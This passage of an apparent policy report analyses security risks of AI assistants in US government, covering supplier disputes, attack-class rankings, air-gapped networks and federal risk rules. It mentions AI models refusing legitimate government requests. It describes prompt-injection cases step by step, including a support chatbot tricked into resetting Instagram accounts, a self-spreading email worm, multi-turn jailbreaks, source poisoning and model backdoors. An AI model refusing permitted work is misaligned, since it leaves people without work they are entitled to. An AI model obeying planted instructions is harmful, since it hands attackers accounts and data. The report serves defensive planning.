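A supplier can also change an assistant's behaviour without modifying the model, by rewriting its system instructions, tightening a filter or altering how it retrieves documents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, because the agency was using the general commercial version rather than one adapted for government. A supplier that tightened a filter overnight could cause similar refusals for an office whose work resembles something the supplier wants to prevent.

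Silent updates also make a compromise harder to notice. If answers often change without explanation, staff have no reason to suspect tampering. An agency that holds the model file can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the version it approved. An agency that rents the service can ask it the same few hundred questions every day, which would reveal many changes but not their cause. It should also ask the supplier to give notice of each change, record the version with every answer, and keep the old version running long enough for the agency to retest and compare the new one. The agency should not stay on the old version indefinitely, because resistance to planted instructions improved a lot between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. The section on calculating the risk explains when a change requires a new approval.

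### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The best-known dispute with a supplier began over contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening either to declare it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

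Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation just over an hour later and formally issued it on 3 March under two laws. The department then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic could commit sabotage by disabling or altering the model during military operations, as Emil Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March. The government has since dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

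Its remaining argument concerns reliability. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and Claude has refused some government requests. An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael says the company expected the department to call in real time to request exceptions to its bans, and a commander can't easily plan around such a call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier of critical military AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because its terms exclude weapons development (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

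Anthropic replies that its usage limits for the department exist only in the contract and that it cannot enforce them technically. Before the designation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to the operation. The refusals at the CDC involved the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve them.

The government's conduct also weakens its case. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. Seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing that the department had reached its conclusion first and found its reasons afterwards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warned that developers will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon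 dislikes can lead to a designation.

Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

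The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case refers to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The other law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The appeals court held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation and that the supplier needs no bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The courts also disagreed about the facts of the retaliation claim. The appeals court attributed the Pentagon's action to the failed negotiations rather than to Anthropic's criticism.

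Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stands. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

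The legal designation is a poor guide to the security risk. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the appeals court's reasons concern refusals and future changes. A risk assessor who files the designation under "compromise" would look for an intruder instead of these risks. The risks are real, but other suppliers also train models to refuse some requests, so a tester should give every assistant the unit's legitimate but sensitive tasks and record which ones it declines.

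### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models remained available.

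The government cited national security in its letter but gave no details, so most of what is known about its reasons comes from Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. A plausible justification for the order is that a jailbreak could give foreign attackers the hacking skills of a very capable model, and officials may have known more than they could disclose. In May, Michael had already called an earlier Mythos model a national security matter because it was good at finding software flaws.

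Anthropic objected that the demonstration it saw had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), the company described the method as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It added that probably no supplier can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible.

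Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the order was proportionate. The order's speed matters more to customers. It took effect almost at once, so a government office that had built its work around Fable 5 had no chance to move that work beforehand.

### Lawful orders and continuity planning

Threat models list adversaries, and an agency doesn't normally defend itself against its own government's lawful orders. A safeguard that kept Fable 5 open to foreign nationals after 12 June would have violated one such order. For a US agency, an order like this therefore belongs mainly in continuity planning, which covers how work continues when a service stops for any reason. The threat model should still record the assumption that the service will continue and refer to the continuity plan.

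An allied ministry, by contrast, should include the supplier's home government in its threat model, even though the two countries are allies, because that government can stop the service and may also be able to demand data or changes. The ministry can't veto such a decision and may have good reason to protect itself from one. The order of 12 June was aimed at foreign nationals, so a British or Australian official would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality.

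Withdrawal also creates openings for adversaries. Staff who lose an approved assistant may turn to unapproved tools. Administrators rushing to connect a replacement may give it too many permissions or forget to cancel the old agent's keys. A hostile intelligence service might try to provoke a suspension by publicising a jailbreak, since a report of one apparently led to the June order. Every agency's threat model should include these dangers, even if the agency is in the supplier's home country.

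Few US agencies seem to have had a plan in February. Trump's order allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, but the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency should do that work before it relies on an assistant. The work has to cover contractors' products, because some contain a commercial model that the agency never bought directly.

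### Country of origin

Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring certain foreign AI systems. The ban covers DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, as well as systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Secretary of Defense may grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for military work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) also reports that section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

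The best argument for such a ban is that a government can pressure companies under its control. An intelligence service could order a developer to hand over users' data or plant a backdoor, which no outside test can rule out. There is also some direct evidence about DeepSeek. CAISI reported in September 2025 that agents built on one of its models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading US models it tested. CAISI is a US government body and those models are now old, but government assistants face this kind of attack.

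That result also supports testing models instead of judging them by their country of origin, because resistance to planted instructions varies widely among American models too. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5. Poisoned training data can also affect American models. A Chinese model that an agency runs on an isolated server can't send data to China, although it could still contain a backdoor.

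A developer's country of origin is a reasonable indication of who could force it to betray its customers, but buyers can infer little from it about how well a product resists other attackers. A ban on adversaries' models makes sense for sensitive work because testing can't replace trust in the developer, but domestic products should still undergo the same tests as foreign ones. Buyers also need to ask which model a product is built on, since a domestic company can adapt a foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) and sell it under its own name.

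### One supplier, several, or a self-hosted model

Lu and colleagues advise governments to diversify their suppliers, hardware, experts and energy sources so that no single failure stops everything. This is good advice for dealing with outages, but diversifying has less simple effects on the risks of compromise and shared flaws.

| Arrangement | Compromise | Outage or withdrawal | Shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
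| One supplier | One company to vet, but a breach can affect every user | All work with the assistant can stop at once | One successful attack may work across the whole department |
| Several suppliers | More companies to break into; less damage per breach only if each assistant reaches different data | Work can move to another assistant that the agency has already tested | Fewer, but some attacks work on several models, and suppliers may share a cloud |
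| Self-hosted open-weight model | No supplier access after the download, but the file may contain a backdoor and the agency must secure its own servers | The developer can't withdraw it, but the agency's own equipment can fail | Attackers have the same weights and can practise unseen |

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. With three independent suppliers, the chance of at least one breach is almost 6 percent. If all three assistants can search the same files, the risk to those files is nearly triple what it would be with one supplier. If each can search only a third of the files, the expected loss is about the same as with one supplier, and a single breach can't expose them all. GenAI.mil now has three suppliers, so confidentiality depends on how the department divides its data among them.

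A self-hosted model gives the agency the most control over changes. The agency can keep one version for as long as it likes, scan the weights for backdoors and cut the server off from the internet. But every adversary already has the weights, as if they had been stolen from a commercial supplier. Lu and colleagues point out that most models described as open source come without full details of their training and data. A small agency without specialists may run such a model less securely than a large supplier would.

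For everyday office work, a department could use one main assistant and keep a second in reserve. The reserve would come from a different supplier, preferably on a different cloud, and would be approved in advance but have no access to sensitive files until it's needed. This keeps most of the protection against outages without permanently exposing the same data to two suppliers. A self-hosted model is a better reserve for the few tasks that must continue even if every commercial supplier withdraws. Units should practise the switch, for example by working on the reserve assistant for a day, to find any instructions or agents written for the main model that fail on the other.

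## Which attack classes matter most, by setting

No agency has the staff to prepare equally for planted instructions, stolen accounts, leaks, poisoned models and failing suppliers. Which to prepare for first depends on the assistant.

### Five criteria

Attack classes can differ in five ways that matter for this choice:

- *Access* is what an adversary needs before the first attempt. The less it takes, the more people can try.
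- *Attempts* means how often the adversary can try before running out of money, time or opportunities.
- *Detection* is the chance that somebody notices in time to limit the harm.
- *Worst consequence* depends on the assistant's permissions and on what people decide because of its answers.
- *Reversibility* matters because an agency can reset a password but can't make a foreign intelligence service forget a document.

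There are no public counts of attacks on government assistants by class, so the ratings and rankings below are our own judgement. A class ranks high if many adversaries could try it often and the worst result is serious. If two classes are close in rank, the one whose harm is harder to undo goes first.

| Attack class | Access needed | Attempts | Chance of detection | Worst consequence | Can the agency undo it? |
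|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A way to put text where the assistant will read it | Many, at almost no cost | Low, unless logs tie each action to its source | Anything the assistant's permissions allow | Rarely, for leaks and deletions |
| Jailbreak or other manipulation by the user | An account; on a public chatbot, none | Many | Fair, since the messages are in the log | Anything the chatbot's permissions allow | Often, for changed records |
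| Stolen account or insider misuse | A working login | Unlimited until someone notices | Fair, if someone watches for unusual searches | Loss of everything the account can search | The access, but not the loss |
| Careless disclosure | None, since staff do it themselves | Every working day | Good on office computers, poor on private phones | Loss of a large sensitive file | No |
| Manipulated sources | A web page, or write access to a collection | Many | Low | A harmful decision | The text, but often not the decision |
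| Poisoned model | A way into the training data | Few, with months between them | Very low | Hidden commands or false answers for years | Only by replacing the model |
| Compromise of the supplier | A foothold at the supplier | Few | Depends on the supplier | Harm to every customer at once | Slowly |

Careless disclosure isn't an attack, but it competes for the same money and attention.

Jailbreaks matter less in most settings than their publicity suggests. Dille (2026) reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that the safety guardrails of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. An adversary who can get such material from the public product gains little by jailbreaking the government's version, unless that version has data or permissions the public one lacks.

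### The ranking in five settings

| Setting | Ranked first | Ranked second | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing service chatbot | Manipulation by users | Manipulated sources | Anyone can try, as often as they like |
| Office assistant on an unclassified network | Stolen account or insider misuse | Indirect prompt injection | One login opens everything its owner may search |
| Agent with write access | Indirect prompt injection | Stolen account or insider misuse | A stranger's text can cause actions that nobody can undo |
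| Assistant on an isolated classified network | Insider misuse | Hostile text in imported documents | Outsiders get few attempts, while insiders are already inside |
| Assistant that supports operational decisions | Manipulated sources | Poisoned model | A false answer may cost lives before anyone checks it |

#### Public-facing service chatbots

A public chatbot accepts text from anyone, and automated attack attempts can arrive fast. On 17 June 2026, AI agents looking for school statistics sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website and then tried SQL injection, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*. The department found no damage. The agents targeted an ordinary website, but a chatbot on the same site would be just as easy to reach.

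Attackers can also spread a request over a conversation. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) describes how they ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate messages, or cite the chatbot's earlier answers as a precedent for going a little further. A filter that judges each message separately can miss both. Patil proposes a seven-layer defence that follows the whole conversation. In a simulation, four of the layers detected 72.9 percent of attacks but also raised false alarms on 13.8 percent of harmless messages, which is probably too many for a service such as a benefits office to block. Flagging doubtful messages instead of blocking them all reduced the effective rate of false alarms to 2.9 percent.

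There appears to be no well-documented case of an attacker hijacking a government's own service chatbot. The nearest one involves a company's chatbot and two official Instagram accounts, those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. At the end of May 2026, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on both. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the method from a video that the hackers released:

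1. The attacker connects through a server near the account owner's usual home town and asks Instagram for a password reset.
2. Instagram offers a chat with its owner Meta's AI support assistant.
3. The attacker tells the assistant to link the account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker uses it to set a new password.

IBTimes UK's *A Single Chatbot Request Was All It Took* reported that Meta acknowledged intruders had exploited the chatbot and said it had fixed the problem. The attack needed no hidden text and apparently no jailbreak. The chatbot was a confused deputy because it could change an account's email address without establishing who was asking. Anyone who had seen the instructions on the messaging service Telegram could try the attack. The intruders' crude posts gave them away, but the Washington think tank FDD (2026) warned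 that attackers could use similar access to send subtle false messages from a leader's account.

A government chatbot that can change which bank account receives a pension would have the same weakness, and the consequences would be worse. The hackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. An agency should therefore leave identity checks to ordinary software that the chatbot can't override.

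If a chatbot can only answer questions, a user who manipulates it mostly spoils their own answer. Manipulated sources matter most in this setting, because one false document can mislead every citizen who asks about its subject. Patil cites an experiment in which five malicious documents in a collection of a million achieved success rates of up to 90 percent. An attacker who can't add documents to the collection can try publishing false material on the web instead. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states that researchers believe was built for AI chatbots to read.

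#### Office assistants on unclassified networks

A stolen login ranks first because it gives access to so much and takes no special skill to use. Indirect prompt injection ranks second because its success depends on how the agency has connected the assistant. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox and had no API through which other programs could use it. If so, an attacker who emails a soldier needs the soldier to copy the text into the assistant. The official also complained of being unable to build agents. Colleagues have built many with Agent Designer, so the official may have meant agents that work across other software.

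Injection should also rank first for an office assistant that reads incoming mail and whose answers can load images or links from outside, as Copilot's could in the EchoLeak case.

#### Agents with write access

Prompt injection matters most for agents that can send, delete or pay, because a successful attack can have effects outside the conversation. Account theft ranks second only because the attacker must first steal an account. Write access also covers actions with very different risks. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that manage computer networks, separates low-risk evidence gathering from sensitive reads and unsafe actions. Reading a router's status helps find a fault, while changing its settings can disconnect a base. An agency that ranks its agents by their most dangerous permitted action will review the highest-risk agents first.

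#### Assistants on isolated classified networks

In isolated deployments, misuse by insiders matters most. Isolation removes most outsiders' access to the assistant and nearly all of their feedback on whether an attack worked, but staff keep both. They can ask the assistant for conclusions that no single file contains and memorise them, so a search at the gate would find nothing. Hostile text ranks second because it still arrives in imported documents.

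#### Assistants that support operational decisions

*Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the May 2026 agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, where commercial AI is meant to help combine data and support decisions. Officials gave no details of how staff will use the tools, according to *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* (Financial Express). Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's software for combining military data, had already tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

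An adversary in this setting can mislead a commander without controlling the assistant. A few false reports that a bridge is closed may be enough to send a convoy down the wrong road. The commander may have only minutes to decide, so false reports are less likely to be detected than in an office, and nobody can reverse the result. A poisoned model ranks second because it is much harder to arrange. The model's refusals offer little protection because they aren't designed to detect false data. In any case, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), which cites documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

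### The case for putting hijacked agents first

Across all five settings, indirect prompt injection of agents that use tools is the strongest candidate for first place. The argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders can supply the agent's input.
2. Attempts are cheap.
3. No complete fix exists.
4. Permissions turn text into action.

*Outsiders can supply the input* to any agent that reads mail, bids, applications or web pages, but not to one that reads only a closed collection. An agency can check this for each agent by listing its sources and asking who can write to them.

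*Attackers can try repeatedly.* An email costs nothing, and a failed attempt usually has no consequences for the sender. A successful attack may also generate further attempts. Researchers demonstrated this with Morris II, a worm described by Help Net Security. An email carried a hostile prompt into an AI mail assistant's database, and the assistant then wrote emails containing both the prompt and sensitive information. Any colleague's assistant that read one of those emails could do the same. Repeated attempts are riskier for an attacker who must stay hidden, because each email leaves evidence.

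*No complete fix exists.* David C's argument supports this premise, and recent experiments show that partial fixes can be fragile. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested agents that held a secret. A policy against revealing it "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9 percent to zero, but a policy that only named particular behaviours let 48.8 percent through. More encouragingly, the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, whereas the model that developers access directly leaked up to 100 percent of the time. However, the researchers couldn't see what protected the product, and 48 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of about 6 percent. The premise therefore holds, even though most attacks on the newest models fail.

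*An agent's permissions let untrusted text trigger actions.* *The Framing Gap* lists three ingredients of data theft: a secret in the agent's input, untrusted content and the ability to act on the outside world. Removing any one prevents the theft. An agent that can delete records or pay invoices can do harm without a secret, so untrusted content and the ability to act are enough. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agents, adds that the danger grows when an agent reads screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard, because almost anything on the screen can then contain an instruction.

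If all four premises hold, hijacking an agent is a serious threat by every criterion. Using a stolen account requires a login, poisoning takes months, and manipulating sources works only if a person acts on the answer. Hijacking an agent requires none of these. But the argument is only as strong as its first and fourth premises for a given agent, and both depend on the agency's choices. The argument is also about what could happen, and gives no evidence that such attacks are common.

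### Do stolen passwords and careless staff matter more?

One objection is that familiar failures still cause more known losses. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the largest risk on GenAI.mil is that people who find the tool convenient gradually lose discipline. It offers no incident data from the platform, but the wider figures are broadly consistent with its argument.

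The largest public collection of breach data is the annual report of the US telecommunications company Verizon. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries. Software flaws have replaced stolen passwords as the most common way in. They began 31 percent of the breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), while stolen credentials began 13 percent, according to TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026). But Passwork, which sells password software, points out that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39 percent of breaches. Shadow AI was the third most common activity that led to leaks without malicious intent.

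Verizon's *Public Administration (NAICS 92)* attributes 59 percent of an older set of 1,085 public-sector breaches to insiders and 41 percent to outsiders. Mistakes were the most common cause, most often sending information to the wrong recipient. An assistant that drafts and addresses mail could make this mistake more or less common, but the data are too old to show which.

The objection is right about recorded losses, because confirmed losses from prompt injection are tiny by comparison. Researchers disclosed most of the known flaws, including those in GitHub Copilot, the coding agent Devin and other products that *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) cites.

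Incident records would be poor at showing such attacks, though. GovWin's *Federal Cybersecurity Incident Metrics Indicate Opportunities* lists nine attack vectors under which US agencies file incidents, including email, removable media and improper usage. Their definitions had not changed since the 2018 budget year. An official who discovered that a planted sentence had made an agent send out a file would probably file the case under email. More likely, nobody would discover it, because the log would show an authorised agent doing authorised work. Agencies have missed causes before, identifying no attack vector for nearly 27 percent of incidents in 2018, according to Security Magazine. ExecutiveGov reported 32,211 incidents in the 2023 budget year, most of them minor, so a few hijacked assistants would be hard to find among them.

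Under-reporting doesn't justify assuming a large number of unreported cases. It also affects the other classes, since an agency rarely learns what staff paste into a chatbot on a private phone. Verizon's 2026 figures also describe cases from 2025, before agents became common in government offices, so the low counts are weak evidence about agents that can now send email.

The objection should prevail when an agency sets its whole security budget. Multi-factor login and fast patching protect every system, including the assistant, and an agency that lacks them should start there. Hijacking comes first in the narrower decision of whether to let an agent that reads outside text take actions. The two priorities often lead to the same work, such as removing excessive permissions, which limits what both a thief and a hijacked agent can do. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene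 Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that intruders exploited no software flaw in 83 percent of the incidents in which they gained higher privileges, and it points to misconfigurations, excessive permissions and credential abuse.

### Do ordinary errors matter more?

Assistants also do harm without an adversary. Patil recounts that New York City's MyCity chatbot advised businesses to break housing discrimination and employment rules before the city shut it down. He also cites a British test of 11 models on 22,066 citizens' questions, in which the models tried to answer almost every question and got some tax deadlines and welfare rules wrong. Isolating a system doesn't prevent this kind of harm. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks about missiles when the system holds mostly documents about tanks.

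For a public chatbot that only answers questions, this objection is convincing. MyCity gave wrong answers to business owners who asked in good faith, whereas someone who manipulates a chatbot is usually the only person who sees the bad answer. An agency should test such a chatbot for accuracy before it pays for elaborate attack tests.

Agents with write access are different because an attacker chooses the error. A random mistake in an account number often makes a payment bounce. An attacker names an account that works, picks a large invoice and can repeat the instruction next week. The usual safeguards against error are also weaker against attack. An auditor who checks one payment in a hundred will get a fair estimate of the error rate, but has only a 1 percent chance of selecting the single payment that an attacker redirected. A limit on how much an agent may pay works against both error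 and attack.

### What stops at an air gap and what crosses it

Isolated networks are the hardest case for a ranking that puts attacks through outsiders' text first, because they seem to keep that text out. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from the defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, counts prompt injection among the risks of cloud services and presents air-gapped AI as a secure alternative. *IL5/6 won’t save you*, from F5, which sells network security, argues that a model at Impact Level 6 is still open to injection once a malicious prompt reaches it. The MIT report's position is convincing about data leaving the network, but F5's is more convincing about text entering it.

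An "isolated" network can be either firewalled or air-gapped. A firewalled network still has a physical connection to the outside, with rules that limit what can use it. An air-gapped network has no such connection, so data crosses only on physical media or through a one-way transfer device, as the software vendor VIDIZMO explains. The table assumes an air gap.

| Attack | What stops | What still crosses |
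|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Live web pages and mail from outside | The same text, once someone imports the document |
| Theft through a link or image address | The request, since it has no route out | Files and answers that people carry out |
| Stolen login | Use from another country | Use by someone at a terminal inside |
| Manipulated sources | Changes to a page after its import | False claims in the imported copy |
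| Poisoned model | Downloads that a backdoor tries to start | The backdoor itself, in the model file |
| Interference by the supplier | Remote changes and shutdowns | Whatever the next update contains |

*Documents* are the most important route, because intelligence staff import adversaries' texts on purpose. Captured letters and intercepted messages come from the people the network is meant to keep out. *SerenAI* (2026), which describes a document system for organisations that want to avoid outside clouds, recommends testing for instructions in contracts, email chains, annexes, scanned text and metadata. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), which presents a small model for security analysts on isolated machines, treats every image as attacker-controlled, since even a screenshot of a malicious program can carry an instruction.

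An attacker who plants instructions in a text can't tell whether anyone imported it into the network, which model read it or what happened next. He can practise on a public product first, but he can't do the repeated refinement against the target that makes injection dangerous elsewhere. His most realistic aim is to slant an assessment. If the assistant also has write access inside the network, he might get it to delete or alter files there.

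*Data on its way out* needs a carrier. The security company ESET traced how a spy group called GoldenJackal stole from isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and later attacked a European government body with newer tools. In the embassy case, the attack worked roughly like this, though ESET had to infer the opening steps:

1. Malware on an ordinary office computer copies itself to a USB stick and probably disguises itself as a folder.
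2. Someone plugs the stick into an isolated computer and opens the false folder.
3. The malware records details of that computer on the stick.
4. When the stick returns to the office computer, the malware sends the details to the attackers and receives new programs.
5. On the next visit to the isolated computer, those programs run without anyone opening them.

Another component sent stolen files from the stick to the attackers. All 17 toolkits of this kind that ESET had counted by 2021 also used USB sticks to carry data, according to Vumetric's *Researches Detail 17 Malicious Frameworks Used to Attack Air-Gapped Networks* (2021). Such operations take far more resources than an attack over the internet, so few adversaries can attempt them. An assistant on the isolated network could make them more rewarding. Malware in an analyst's session might use the assistant to condense a whole archive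 into a one-page summary, which is easier to smuggle out than the archive. No public case of this seems to exist.

A backdoor in a model can still work on an isolated network, because a trigger such as a date or a folder name doesn't need a connection. Isolation would stop the backdoor from downloading a program from the attacker, but not from lowering a fuel estimate. If the agency holds the model file, as it may in this setting, it can scan the file before installation.

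Updates may introduce something malicious, but skipping them leaves an old model's known weaknesses in place. The import station is the natural place to test every new version. Staff there should also label imported documents as untrusted. Otherwise, someone could mistake a sentence from a captured letter for a colleague's work a month later.

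## What official risk frameworks require

Before a US federal agency can use an AI assistant, whether on an isolated or a connected network, a named official has to accept the risk. The procedure for that decision is older than language models, and most new rules for AI add to it rather than replace it.

### How an official approves a system

A federal information security law, FISMA, obliges US agencies to protect their systems. NIST, the US standards institute, turned that duty into a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. For an office assistant it runs roughly like this:

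1. The system's owner describes its purpose, its users, the information it will handle and where its boundary lies.
2. The owner rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.
3. Security staff choose controls to match, such as multi-factor login, encryption and logging.
4. Engineers put the controls in place.
5. Assessors test them. Weaknesses that remain go on a list with a deadline for each.
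6. The authorising official reads the results and decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.
7. Staff monitor the system and reassess its controls until the authorisation expires.

The official approves a combination of people, processes and technology for one mission. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that the same software currently needs a separate authorisation when other people use it for another mission. GenAI.mil makes this principle harder to apply. A sergeant who builds an agent to sort supply requests gives the platform a new purpose, and perhaps new data, but may never return to step 1.

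The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (version 2, July 2025), from the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer, explains how the procedure applies to AI. Its suggested controls are optional, but the authorisation itself is mandatory. The guide lets each part of the department set its own risk tolerance, so two commands could accept different residual risks for the same assistant.

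### Where an assistant fits badly

An AI assistant's behaviour varies, so it may resist a planted instruction on one attempt and follow it on the next. This is why CAISI's attacks succeeded more often when its testers repeated them. Assessors normally record a control as satisfied or not satisfied, which works for a server that should lock an account after several wrong passwords, because the server does the same thing every time. When the control protects an assistant, an official who sees only "satisfied" doesn't learn how skilled the assessors were or how many attempts they made.

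*An assistant's inputs are open-ended.* NIST's catalogue includes a control for checking input, which might require a date field to accept only dates. But no format rule can block every hostile sentence in a contractor's proposal without also blocking some honest ones. An assistant could pass this check by accepting only approved file types, even though the danger is in the text inside the files.

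The tailoring guide says that AI systems may change continually while in use, for example when someone adds a model or updates the training data. It recommends that owners review what a system produces and consider whether its outputs call for a higher category. This comes closer than most official advice to dealing with aggregation. If a maintenance assistant's answers together reveal which units will be short of helicopters, its owner could move it to a higher category. However, the guide suggests doing this review at least at every reauthorisation, and the assistant may have answered thousands of questions by then.

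People were criticising approvals based on a system's state at a single moment long before AI assistants. Carroll dates the main reform efforts to about 2013. The Pentagon's latest response is its Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which the CIO's office presents as a shift towards automation, continuous monitoring and a nearly real-time view of risk. This approach suits problems that a scanner can find, such as unpatched servers, but no such scanner exists for susceptibility to planted instructions, which testers can measure only by attacking the assistant.

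Carroll proposes doing this with AI agents that attack each system throughout its life. She wants officials to rely on these tests, rather than a checklist, for the less important controls. She also warns that an adversary who obtained the collected results would learn where every system is weak, and that officials might trust the automated testers too much.

### What Congress has ordered

Three sections of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 budget year, which became law on 18 December 2025, directly concern assistants. They bind the Secretary of Defense, and apply to staff and suppliers only through the policies and contract rules he issues.

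*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the US Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering, theft of models through their outputs, supply-chain attacks, and model serialisation attacks, in which a saved model file contains malicious code that runs when a computer loads it. It must also include testing, monitoring and staff training. A report to Congress on existing practice and its gaps was due by 31 August 2026.

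*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for the AI that the Department of Defense buys, and rules that make contractors follow it. The strictest rules must give protection similar to that given to national security systems. Section 1513 names data poisoning, insider threats, tampering and theft, but not prompt injection. The Congressional Research Service lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the text of that section doesn't mention it.

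The difference affects suppliers because a planted instruction leaves the model's weights untouched. A contractor could guard the weights perfectly and still deliver an assistant that follows malicious instructions in an email. The department could read "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" broadly enough to include injection, but a narrow reading would leave it out of the contract rules. Section 1513 also sets no deadline for finishing the framework, only for a progress update to Congress, which was due by 16 June.

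*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team to assess the Defense Department's AI models. The team must finish a standard assessment method by 1 June 2027. The department must use it to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028, almost 25 months after GenAI.mil opened.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and a compromise could do serious harm. GenAI.mil easily has enough users, but an agent that 40 logistics officers share does not, unless the department assesses it as part of the platform. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also criticise undefined terms such as "governance structures", which make it hard for Congress to judge the team's progress.

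### Whether the Pentagon has complied

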